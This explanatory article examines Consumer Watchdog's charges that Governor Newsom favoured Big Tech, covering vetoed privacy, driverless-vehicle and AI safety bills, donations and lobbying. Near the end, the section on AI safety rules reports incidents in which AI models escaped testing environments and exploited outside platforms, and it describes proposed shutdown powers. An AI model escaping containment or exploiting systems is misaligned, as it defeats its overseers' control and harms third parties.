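# Consumer Watchdog's criticism of Gavin Newsom's record on Big Tech and AI

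## Who is Consumer Watchdog, and what does it hold against Newsom?

Consumer Watchdog is a nonprofit consumer advocacy group in Los Angeles. It works mainly on insurance rates, energy prices, health care and privacy, through lawsuits, ballot measures and lobbying state government. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, has governed California since January 2019 and leaves office in January 2027. The group accuses him of siding with technology companies on AI, personal data and self-driving vehicles. It argues that he publicizes the technology bills he signs but vetoes those that would bind the companies.

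### The group and its money

Harvey Rosenfield, a lawyer who had worked for Ralph Nader's Public Citizen, founded Consumer Watchdog in 1985. He then wrote Proposition 103, a ballot measure on insurance, and organized its campaign. It passed in 1988 with 51% of the vote, though opponents spent over $80 million by the group's count. The measure ordered insurers to cut their rates by at least 20% and to get the state's approval before new rates took effect. It also lets consumer groups intervene in those rate reviews and collect fees for the work, an arrangement that is now a source of conflict between the group and insurers.

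Jamie Court has been president of Consumer Watchdog since 2003. Justin Kloczko, a former newspaper reporter, covers technology and privacy. The group was interested in privacy long before its quarrel with Newsom. While campaigning for a financial privacy law in 2002, it published partial Social Security numbers of legislators who opposed the bill, to show how cheaply anyone could buy them. In 2010 it ran a cartoon in Times Square that portrayed Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, as an exploitative ice-cream salesman.

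Consumer Watchdog (2018) told the state insurance department that its funding comes mainly from public contributions, grants, awards of attorneys' fees and intervenor fees. The mix varies widely from year to year. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Consumer Watchdog* page show $1.3 million in contributions and $3.6 million in program fees for 2019, compared with $2.5 million in contributions and just under $1 million in fees for 2023. Grantable's *Consumer Watchdog* profile, which also draws on tax filings, lists $3.6 million in foundation grants between 2020 and 2024. The Sustainable Markets Foundation gave the most, about $1.5 million, followed by the Schmidt Family Foundation, the charity of Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, which gave $950,000. According to Grantable, total revenue rose from $3.4 million in 2023 to $5.9 million in 2024.

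### The charge

Kloczko set out the case against Newsom in Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, just after the governor finished with the legislature's bills in September 2024. The governor's office had put out a press release about 17 AI bills that he had signed. Kloczko picked out three of them, which require developers to disclose the data they use to train AI systems, political committees to disclose AI in their ads, and a risk analysis of AI that the state uses. He then went through the vetoes, most of which the press release had left out. Newsom had vetoed bills on children's data, browser privacy settings and self-driving vehicles, as well as SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for safety. That week, Kloczko wrote, "the governor listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world."

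Anyone can compare the bills to check whether the laws Newsom signed required less of companies than the ones he vetoed. His motive is harder to check. Kloczko called him a Bay Area politician who rose in tandem with Big Tech, and pointed out that TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon, had opposed all five of the vetoed bills Kloczko discussed. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed four. This is suggestive, but it covers only vetoes. Measuring how often TechNet gets its way would also require counting the bills it opposed that Newsom signed, and Kloczko gave no such count.

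Newsom generally answers that California can both protect the public and foster innovation, and that doing so means talking to the companies. "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," he said in New York in 2025, a few weeks before he signed a law requiring AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. Varian reported the remark for the Bay Area News Group in *How corporate leaders and donors shaped Newsom's biggest policy pivots*.

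### How a bill gets past the governor

Every bill in Sacramento has an author, the legislator who carries it. Many also have a sponsor, an outside organization that proposes the bill and campaigns for it. Sponsors include private groups such as Consumer Watchdog and state agencies such as the California Privacy Protection Agency, which co-sponsored the browser bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required browsers to offer an opt-out signal, a setting that tells every website visited not to sell or share the user's data.

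Kloczko thought it odd that Newsom would veto a bill from "his own state agency". The description is a little loose, since voters created the privacy agency in 2020 by passing Proposition 24. Californians for Consumer Privacy had gathered more than 900,000 signatures for the initiative. The agency writes and enforces the state's privacy rules, including the automated decision rules, which apply to businesses that use software to decide such things as whom to hire or lend to.

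The governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill after both houses pass it, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. He has about 30 days for bills that arrive at the end of the session. In even-numbered years the session ends on August 31, and the governor has until September 30 to act on the large batch of bills that arrives then. In odd-numbered years the legislature breaks later, so the signing period runs into October. Consumer Watchdog's attacks on Newsom therefore tend to come in the autumn.

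In California, a bill that the governor leaves unsigned becomes law. A US president can sometimes kill a bill that way, but California has no such "pocket veto", as the California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)* page explains. To veto a bill, the governor has to send it back to the house where it began, and that house enters his objections in its journal, according to the text in Justia's *California Constitution*. Newsom's vetoes therefore come with written reasons, which readers can compare with what the bills would have done.

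The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each house, but California Globe noted that it has not done so since 1979. A company that fails to stop a bill in the legislature can therefore still try to persuade the governor to veto it.

### The refinery profit cap

Consumer Watchdog does not always oppose Newsom. After record gasoline prices in the summer of 2022, he called the legislature into a special session on oil company profits. Senator Nancy Skinner authored the resulting bill, and Attorney General Rob Bonta co-sponsored it. It let the California Energy Commission cap refiners' profits and penalize those that exceeded the cap, and it created an office to monitor the market. When the bill cleared the Assembly, Court welcomed "a watchdog with real teeth" in Consumer Watchdog's *Price Gouging Penalty and Oil Refiner Accountability Bill To Become Law*. The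 Office of the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom Signs Gas Price Gouging Law* (2023) also quoted him: "Governor Newsom has balanced the scales on behalf of millions of Californians".

The law allowed the commission to penalize oil companies for excessive profits but did not require it to, and it never did. By August 2025 the commission had not defined an excessive profit, and two refineries with roughly 18% of the state's refining capacity had announced that they would close. The commission then voted to put off any penalty until 2030. Court called the vote "basically a giveaway to the industry" and said he was "disheartened and disgusted by Newsom", the Associated Press reported (Austin, 2025, *California energy regulators halt efforts to penalize oil companies for high profits*).

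The commission's vice chair, Siva Gunda, defended the pause as a way to protect drivers while the state moves away from fossil fuels. Severin Borenstein, an economist at Berkeley, told Austin that a penalty could raise prices by discouraging production. Court predicted that the pause would instead bring worse price spikes. The oil industry's trade association also got less than it wanted, since it had asked for a 20-year delay and would have preferred repeal.

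The group praised Newsom when he took on an industry and criticized him when his administration backed off, which counts against the idea that it simply dislikes him. Its judgment of him also depends on how it interprets a retreat. Court treated this one as a favor to the companies, while Gunda and Borenstein saw a risk to supply.

### The same method on electric utilities

The group usually adds up what an industry has given a politician and compares the total with what the politician did for that industry. It took the same approach to Newsom's predecessor, Jerry Brown, filing an ethics complaint in 2016 that alleged oil companies had secretly funneled money to Brown's reelection campaign. Its largest recent comparison of this kind concerns electricity.

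Under California law, utilities pay for damage from fires their equipment starts, even without a finding of negligence. In August 2026, during his last legislative session, Newsom pressed lawmakers to limit that liability. His plan would have cut what utilities owe some victims and barred insurers from suing utilities to recover what they had paid homeowners. Newsom argued that victims would get their money sooner and that the state's wildfire fund was about to run out. He also hoped to steady electricity rates. *Newsom returns to a defining California fight* (Austin, 2026) quotes the Berkeley economist Meredith Fowlie, who gave some support to a rethink by saying that utilities can start fires but "don't by themselves create catastrophe". Survivors' groups and Consumer Watchdog fought the plan, as did property insurers, who are usually on the opposite side from Consumer Watchdog.

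Court called it a bailout. In an op-ed on August 16, Court (2026), in *Gavin Newsom is bailing out utility companies*, wrote that the three big for-profit utilities had given the governor's campaigns and causes nearly $1 million during his term. The details are in Consumer Watchdog's *Disinformation Echo Chamber* (2026), a report by its organizing director, Alex Nagy. Her total is $962,500, and it breaks down like this:

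| Recipient | Amount from the utilities |
| --- | --- |
| Campaign for Proposition 1, Newsom's signature ballot measure of 2024 | $455,000 |
| Governor's Cup Foundation, host of his annual policy and fundraising event (2023–2025) | $293,000 |
| Newsom's own campaign committees | about $162,000 |
| Behested payments | $30,000 |
| Committees against the 2021 attempt to recall him | $22,500 |

A behested payment is a donation a company makes to a charity or public agency at an elected official's request. The official must report any of $5,000 or more, and the law sets no maximum.

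So only about a sixth of the money went to committees for Newsom's own election. Consumer Watchdog's press release, *Investigation Maps For-Profit Utilities' $366 Million Disinformation Echo Chamber*, says the utilities spent $366 million on a "political influence machine", but nearly two-thirds of that is charitable giving across the state between 2023 and 2025. A more telling figure is the $7.3 million in utility money that Nagy traced to members of Wildfire Victims First, the utility-financed coalition that campaigned for the plan. She also found that the coalition's spokesman was Nathan Click, Newsom's former communications director.

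Lawmakers rejected Newsom's plan even though, by Nagy's count, the same utilities had given almost $2 million to legislative leaders and committee chairs, about twice what she counted for Newsom. On September 1 the Assembly also put off a vote on a weaker compromise. Its speaker, Robert Rivas, who had received $148,700, said the bill did not deliver enough relief or accountability. Austin (2026), in *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill*, called it a rare loss for the governor. The money may still have bought the utilities a hearing. In the same session, AB 1774, a bill Consumer Watchdog co-sponsored to require independent audits of utilities' wildfire-prevention spending, failed to advance.

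Four weeks later Newsom vetoed two insurance bills for wildfire survivors. The bills had bipartisan support and no opposition, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Vetoes Insurance Reforms For Wildfire Victims After They Oppose Utility Bailout* (2026). The title suggests that the vetoes were retaliation for opposing the bailout. The timing is consistent with that, but is weak evidence for it.

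### What critics hold against the group

Insurers have the longest-running complaint about Consumer Watchdog. Araullo reported in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* that the group collected $1.43 million in intervenor fees that year, 97% of what the insurance department awarded. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, says Consumer Watchdog has "pocketed tens of millions of dollars" through a system that Consumer Watchdog's founder wrote into law, and that its interventions disrupt the market by delaying rate decisions. The association counts $11.2 million since 2013, so "tens of millions" would need large sums from earlier years. Consumer Watchdog opposes changes proposed by Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara to spread the fees among more groups.

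The group defends its fees by pointing to the size of the rate increases it has stopped. In a résumé of its legal work, Consumer Watchdog (2026) claims to have saved Californians over $6 billion since 2003. That is its own estimate, and state reviewers might have cut some of the requested increases without its help. But the fees are so small by comparison that the interventions would pay for themselves even if the true saving were a small fraction of the claim.

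The other complaint is more relevant to the dispute with Newsom because it applies the group's own method to the group. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) summarized a Los Angeles Times investigation of Consumer Watchdog's donors, most of whom the group does not name. Between 2012 and 2015, the group received $260,000 from a nonprofit run by Chris Lehane, a political strategist whose clients included Airbnb. One payment came five weeks before the group joined opposition to a state bill to regulate home-sharing. The group said it opposed the bill on privacy grounds, and Lehane said none of the money came from Airbnb.

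Court told the Times that naming donors could scare them off. He also rejected the comparison with politicians, saying, "We are not a government official with a duty, a public duty." That distinction is fair when it comes to disclosure, but it does less to explain why a donation shortly before a decision should look suspicious for a governor and not for the group.

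## What did it say about Newsom's 2024 vetoes, and what became of those bills?

Newsom vetoed the five bills between September 20 and September 29, 2024. The state has since returned to the subjects of at least four. Newsom signed a browser law in 2025, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026, and in November 2026 Newsom proposed stronger powers over AI companies than the 2024 safety bill contained. Consumer Watchdog was right that some of his reasons for the vetoes were weak, but it left out some of his better ones and misstated one AI company's position.

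### The browser setting

AB 3048, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required browsers and phone operating systems to include the opt-out signal. Californians already had the right to opt out, but had to do so one business at a time. Consumer Watchdog had found that fewer than 1% of Californians used their privacy rights with large data brokers such as Acxiom. In early September, Consumer Watchdog's *Will Newsom Sign These Tech Bills?* called AB 3048 a "no-brainer".

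Newsom's main objection in his *AB 3048 Veto Message* (2024) was that no major mobile operating system had such a setting, and he wanted developers to work out the design before regulators did. He added that most browsers already had the option or let users download a plug-in that did the same job.

Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom's Veto of Bill Allowing Consumers to Globally Opt Out* disputed Newsom's point about browsers. Kloczko replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which made up nearly 90% of the market, had no opt-out option, and that Safari did not even accept a plug-in. The browsers with the signal built in included Mozilla's, Brave and DuckDuckGo, according to MediaPost's *California Governor Vetoes Bill Mandating Browser-Based Opt-Out Signals*. Newsom might be right that most browsers offered the option, but most people used one that didn't. I think the group is right on this point,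 because the share of users matters more than the share of browsers for a law meant to make opting out easy.

Consumer Watchdog didn't answer the objection about phones, though. Neither the press release nor Kloczko's article at the end of the month mentioned that the bill covered operating systems. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes landmark bill for privacy rights*, which also criticized the veto, did mention them. Consumer Watchdog could reasonably have answered that the phone requirement would have started only six months after the privacy agency adopted technical rules for it, which left time to settle the design. It could also have argued that the absence of the setting from every major phone is as much a reason for a mandate as against one.

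Lowenthal tried again in 2025 with AB 566. A California Assembly committee analysis described it as "virtually identical" to the vetoed bill. At that stage it still covered phones and tablets, but the final version covered only browsers. The California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom signs data privacy bills to protect tech users* (2025) that Newsom had signed it on October 8, 2025. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

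That history suggests that the phone requirement was the obstacle. It doesn't show why, since Apple and Google make the main phone systems and would have had to do the work. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3048* (2024) set a start date of January 1, 2026, so the veto made browser users wait about a year longer. The law still doesn't cover phone operating systems.

### Driverless trucks

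On September 27 Newsom vetoed AB 2286, by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry. The bill, which the Teamsters union backed, would have required a human safety operator aboard any self-driving vehicle over 10,000 pounds. It would also have required the DMV to study how heavy self-driving vehicles affect safety and jobs, according to CARB's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), a summary by the state's air regulator. Newsom had vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2023.

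In his message, printed in the California Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), Newsom said 35 jurisdictions allowed testing of heavy self-driving vehicles and California was the only state actively prohibiting them. He pointed to draft DMV rules that would confine the trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and bar them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials. The rules would also require companies to move to driverless operation in phases. He also said his office had offered several rounds of amendments without success.

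Kloczko called the draft rules "weaker" than the bill. They were weaker on the point the bill was about, because they would eventually let a company take the human out of the cab. He also said the DMV's current rules did not require a safety driver for commercial deployment of heavy autonomous trucks. This was true but misleading, because the current rules banned those trucks with or without a driver.

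The California DMV loosened the rules before they became final. It revised the text after a public hearing in June 2025, and its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes a much milder road restriction than the one Newsom had cited. Driverless trucks would have to avoid local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except when taking a direct route between places such as distribution centers and fueling stations. The DMV also dropped a plan to make companies submit every route after commenters called it burdensome.

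The final rules took effect in stages from April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a heavy truck must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before its maker can apply for commercial deployment. Law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), adds that at least 200,000 of those million miles must be in California. Companies must also submit a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, which the DMV can reject. The process is demanding, but companies that win approval can still run trucks with no one in the cab.

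The Teamsters sued the DMV in August 2026 to have the rules repealed. Days later the department issued its first heavy-truck test permits, to Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*). AB 2286 would have allowed that trip too, so the veto will have no practical effect until a company finishes its first 500,000 miles and asks to remove the driver.

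### Crash and failure data

Newsom vetoed a second bill on self-driving vehicles the same day. AB 3061, by Assemblymember Matt Haney, would have required companies testing the vehicles or running them commercially to report collisions and disengagements (when a human driver takes over from the automated system) to the DMV from July 2025. The companies would also have filed quarterly summaries of miles driven, traffic violations and "immobilizations", when a vehicle gets stuck. Starting in January 2028, the DMV would have had to publish the reports within 90 days of receiving them, according to CalMatters' *AB 3061* (2024).

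Newsom supported the aim but called the timeline unworkable for the DMV. He said the draft rules addressed many of the same concerns. The deadline for collecting the reports was tight, since collection would have started ten months after the veto, but the department had more than three years to prepare to publish them.

In its early September preview, Consumer Watchdog argued that the bill imposed "no additional costs onto manufacturers". That was wrong, because the bill required them to file new reports and allowed the DMV to charge fees to cover its own costs. Kloczko's later article left out the 2028 start date for publication, although that date was his best evidence against Newsom's complaint about the timeline.

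The California DMV adopted its rules nine months after the bill's reporting date, and its *DMV Opens Second 15-Day Public Comment Period* (2026) had already proposed a later start for the new data reporting on test vehicles. The rules do cover much of what Haney wanted, including collisions, miles traveled and immobilizations. They also cover hard braking, which was not on his list.

The DMV's rules drop disengagement reports, however. Companies instead report when a test driver took over because a system failure affected the driving. The DMV accepted the argument that the old reports included many routine handovers with no bearing on safety. That's reasonable, but outsiders lose a simple number they could compare from year to year. Consumer Watchdog used the old data to criticize Uber's robotaxi partner Nuro, which drove fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024 and had a higher disengagement rate.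 The DMV's announcement also gave no deadline for publishing reports, the part of AB 3061 that the group cared about most.

Kloczko did not mention that Newsom signed another bill on self-driving vehicles, AB 1777 by Assemblymember Phil Ting, on the day of these two vetoes (California Governor's Office, 2024). The law lets local emergency officials order self-driving vehicles out of an area. The DMV rules that carry it out give a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Since July 2026, police have also been able to send a company a notice when one of its vehicles appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

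### Children's data

AB 1949, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required businesses to get permission before selling or sharing the data of 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes Opt-in Privacy Right For All Minors' Data* (2024). California already required permission for children under 16, but 16- and 17-year-olds, like adults, could only opt out.

Existing law applied only when a business actually knew that the user was a child, and an earlier, broader version of the bill would have removed that condition. A California Senate analysis listed Consumer Watchdog among the supporters of that version. The opponents included industry associations but also Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer privacy group. One likely worry is that businesses would have to check every user's age to comply, which would mean collecting more data.

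Lawmakers restored the knowledge condition before they passed the bill. Kloczko himself called the result "gutted" and said the condition "largely immunizes businesses" from liability. If he is right, children lost fairly little from the veto, and AB 1949 is an odd example of a bill that would have bound the companies.

In his *AB 1949 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that businesses would have to distinguish adults from minors when they collected data, and he feared unanticipated effects on businesses and consumers. This objection fits the earlier version of the bill better than the final one, which applied to businesses that were aware a user was under 18, according to 4As' *California Governor Signs a Bundle of AI Privacy Legislation*, a summary from the advertising industry's trade association. Existing law also already drew an age line at 16. Kloczko could have made these points,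 but his article did not respond to Newsom's reason.

### Safety rules for the largest AI models

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 drew far more attention than the other four. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state attorney general, who could have held the developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have required outside audits too, but developers could have declined to follow the auditors' recommendations.

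In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power rather than their risk. He said smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", while large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

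Kloczko didn't address the argument about size. He described the bill as "simply making companies test for safety", which understates the liability and the audits, and focused on who had fought it. He wrote that opponents including Google, Meta and OpenAI "as well as Anthropic", the maker of the Claude models, had all lobbied Newsom's office to kill the bill.

Anthropic, by contrast, offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and they adopted many of its amendments in August. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not endorse the bill in the letter. He said the company was uncertain and still had concerns about the audit rules and the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred. But he said compliance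 was feasible and did not ask for a veto.

Kloczko knew about the amendments, since his preview in early September mentioned them and said that Anthropic "still" disliked the bill. The letter would have helped his case more than the error did, because in it a company that the bill would have regulated told the governor it could accept the bill.

Kloczko also dismissed the expert group that Newsom convened alongside the veto, complaining that it included a professor who had opposed the bill and founded an AI start-up. The group's 2025 report shaped SB 53, another Wiener bill, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence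 industry*, 2025). It also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties.

SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047. It relies mainly on disclosure, without the earlier bill's mandatory audits or shutdown capability. But it also singles out large developers, and Newsom accepted this once the obligations were milder, so I doubt that the focus on size was his decisive objection in 2024.

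Newsom moved much closer to SB 1047 in 2026. On September 18 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In the same order, he convened another expert panel and told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

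The recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors and, in an emergency, order a model shut down. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

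The recommendations go further on shutdowns than SB 1047, which would have required companies to have an off switch but, as described at the time, left them in charge of it. They also cover all developers, which answers Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 focused only on the largest models. His office said the matter was urgent because of dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Newsom can say that he waited for evidence, as he had promised, but the obvious reply is that SB 1047 was meant to put safeguards in place before such incidents happened. The recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom leaves office in January, so the next governor and legislature will decide what to do with them.

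### The bills he signed

Kloczko criticized the contrast between these vetoes and the 17 AI bills Newsom advertised. Of the three he named, only AB 2013, the training-data law, imposes a duty on AI developers. AB 2355 applies to political committees, and SB 896 applies to the state. None of the three requires developers to make their models safer.

But Kloczko chose the three bills, and they are a small sample of the 17. Companies disliked some of the year's other technology laws. SB 976 limits the "addictive feeds" that social media companies can show to minors and restricts notifications at night and during school hours. Two technology trade groups, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. Newsom had also signed a children's online privacy law in 2022 that NetChoice sued to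 block. In its statement on the browser veto, Consumer Watchdog acknowledged that he had signed the law giving Californians a single way to delete their data from all data brokers.

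## Does the evidence show that industry money and access swayed the governor?

Technology companies gave tens of millions of dollars to causes at Newsom's request, lobbied against bills he vetoed and got time with him. No record made public so far shows that he changed his decision on a technology bill in return. Most of the evidence also fits the simpler explanation that Newsom liked the industry and already shared many of its views.

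### Donations

The largest sums are behested payments, which rose from $12.1 million in 2019 to $226 million in 2020 (Gutierrez and Moore, 2021, *Facebook, Google, Other Corporate Giants Flooded Newsom With Record $226 Million*, Los Angeles Times). The 2020 total was six times what Jerry Brown reported over his last eight years as governor. Facebook gave the most, about $27 million. Most of that paid for gift cards for nursing home workers, according to the Associated Press's *Tech companies spend millions on California political gifts*.

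The case that looks worst for Newsom involves Google. On April 9, 2020, the company gave his office $7 million for public health ads. Days later the state gave Verily, a health company with the same parent as Google, an expanded no-bid contract worth $13.1 million for coronavirus testing. Verily eventually collected more than $68 million under three contracts, which the state ended in early 2021.

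Jamie Court, speaking about corporate donors in general, told Gutierrez and Moore that gifts on this scale raised the question of whether companies were getting "special access and special decisions". Newsom's office denied any link between the payments and the contracts, and Google said it had wanted to help with problems the governor had identified.

Verily's contract was "expanded", so the company was already working for the state before Google's gift. California was also desperate for tests that April and was awarding many contracts without bids. Other donors also won contracts after giving. The consulting firm McKinsey, for example, donated $250,000 worth of work that month and won a $6 million no-bid contract three months later. Gifts may have helped companies get contracts, or large companies with something to offer in a pandemic may have been more likely both to give and to be hired.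 Comparing donors with similar firms that gave nothing would help settle this, but I know of no such comparison. In any case, a testing contract is weak evidence of why Newsom vetoed a privacy bill four years later.

The pandemic explains most of the jump in payments made at Newsom's request. They fell to $2.4 million in the first three months of 2021, from $7 million a year earlier. The total had reached $347.2 million by June 2026, according to the East Bay Times article *Gov. Newsom steered millions to favorite charities* (Sforza, 2026). About 65% of that dates from 2020, which leaves at most about $20 million a year since then.

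Newsom still accounts for more than 62% of the behested payments that California politicians have reported since 2011. About $4.3 million went to the California Partners Project, a nonprofit that his wife launched. Sean McMorris of the good-government group California Common Cause told Sforza that politicians mostly ask for payments from people who have business before them. If so, the overlap between donors and companies with bills at stake is partly a result of whom politicians choose to ask.

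In September 2026, federal prosecutors looking at some of this fundraising subpoenaed records of the California State Protocol Foundation, a nonprofit that helps pay for governors' travel and to which Newsom has steered donations. The subpoenas named no specific crime. As of mid-September, prosecutors had announced no charges and Newsom's office denied wrongdoing, according to Big League Politics' *Federal Criminal Probe Into Gavin Newsom Expands as Investigators Follow the Money* (2026), which relayed reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

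Technology executives have also given directly to Newsom's political campaigns. The Los Angeles Times reported that more than half a dozen executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to fight the 2021 attempt to recall him, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, investor Ron Conway and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. Schmidt's family foundation has also been a large donor to Consumer Watchdog, yet the group kept attacking Google, so a large gift evidently doesn't always win the recipient's agreement.

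### Lobbying

Lobbying reports are more useful than donation records because they name bills. But a company usually reports one total for a long list of bills. Facebook and Google, for example, spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on the AI safety bill SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. The state also barely checks the reports. It completed five lobbying audits between 2019 and 2025, less than 1% of the number the law requires, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Skirts Mandated Checks on Lobbyists Spending Millions* (2026).

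Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Consumer Watchdog pointed to a Fast Company report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Axiom Advisors to lobby against the bill. Jason Kinney, who leads Axiom, worked on Newsom's transition team after the 2018 election and then registered as a lobbyist with the firm, according to CalMatters (2018). In November 2020, Newsom attended Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry, an expensive restaurant, violating the state's Covid guidelines. Justin Kloczko wrote that many of the bill's opponents "have Newsom's ear".

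The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) includes Axiom's response that Kinney kept a firewall between his work for Newsom and Axiom's clients, and that he earned money only from his own clients. Axiom said this almost four years before SB 1047 reached Newsom. The firewall, as described, would not have stopped Kinney's colleagues from lobbying the governor's office. Andreessen Horowitz hired a well-connected firm, but the public evidence doesn't show who at Axiom spoke to Newsom's staff or whether the lobbying made any difference.

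Marc Andreessen, the investment firm's co-founder, publicly thanked Newsom for the veto, as Roll Call (2024) reported. But Newsom had also heard objections to the bill from Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Kloczko attributed some of that opposition to money too, noting that technology companies made up nearly half of the top 20 career donors to Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Khanna fits this explanation poorly, because a year earlier he had supported a bill to restrict driverless trucks and attacked Newsom for vetoing it.

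**Driverless trucks.** That bill was AB 316, which would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. It passed with 105 votes in favor and six against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*. The Lever's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required* listed what the industry had spent on lobbying in 2023 by the time of the veto that September:

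| Company or group | Amount | What the money covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association | $90,000 | AB 316 and other self-driving vehicle policy |
| Waymo | $80,000 | AB 316, truck regulations and other measures |
| Aurora | $75,000 | AB 316 and truck regulations |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | $56,000 | AB 316 and nearly two dozen other bills |
| Daimler Trucks | $32,000 | AB 316 |

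That comes to $333,000, though only Daimler's share was for AB 316 alone. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also bought a $263.64 dinner in May for Dee Dee Myers, the head of Newsom's business development office, and a colleague. In August that office took the rare step of formally opposing the bill. It told The Lever that it had met with both sides and wanted to encourage innovation and jobs. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because existing law already gave regulators enough authority over the trucks.

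Khanna blamed "big donors" for the veto. The dinner would be better evidence for that if Myers's office had supported the bill or been neutral before May, but nothing public shows that it was either. Newsom had appointed a Silicon Valley businessman, Steve Gordon, to run the DMV, and Newsom said that same month that he had "great confidence" in Gordon's team. He also vetoed the follow-up bill in 2024. It looks more like Newsom already preferred to leave the matter to the DMV than like lobbyists changed his mind.

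The Connected Commerce Council presents itself as a voice for small businesses and lists Google and Amazon among its funders. In 2024 it opposed AB 3048, the browser privacy bill, and warned in its petition *Tell Governor Newsom to Veto AB 3048* that the bill would "destroy years of investment and customer relationships". Google also emailed businesses that had taken part in its training program to argue against the bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025).

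After the veto, Kloczko said in Consumer Watchdog's statement that Google's apparent power over the governor's office was "troubling". A Consumer Reports analyst similarly told The Record that Google had gone "all out in lobbying against this bill".

Newsom's veto message did not use the petition's argument about small businesses. His remark that most browsers already offered an opt-out was closer to the California Chamber of Commerce's letter asking for the veto, *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), which said browsers and phone systems "already compete" on privacy controls. But his main objection, about phones, is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's claim.

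Much the same campaign failed a year later. Google again emailed small businesses, this time about AB 566, the new version of the bill, and reported paying the Chamber almost $100,000 for lobbying in 2025. Google took no public position on the bill. On September 30 the Connected Commerce Council asked for another veto in its *Request to Veto AB 566 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2025). Newsom signed the bill eight days later.

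By then the bill no longer covered phones, and its author, Josh Lowenthal, had delayed it and added liability protections for browser companies. He told The Markup that a previously vetoed bill needs "some give-and-take". Google didn't get its veto in 2025, but the 2024 veto may have helped it get a milder law, an influence that a count of vetoes wouldn't show.

### Access

Newsom's friendships in the industry are older than his governorship. Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin attended his 2008 wedding, and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. In September 2024, backstage at Benioff's annual conference, Newsom listened to two AI leaders argue for and against SB 1047. He told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like that "depends on who the last person on the call was".

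This is about as close as Newsom has come to saying that access matters. But he was talking about how persuasive callers are, and people on both sides were trying to persuade him. Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported the bill.

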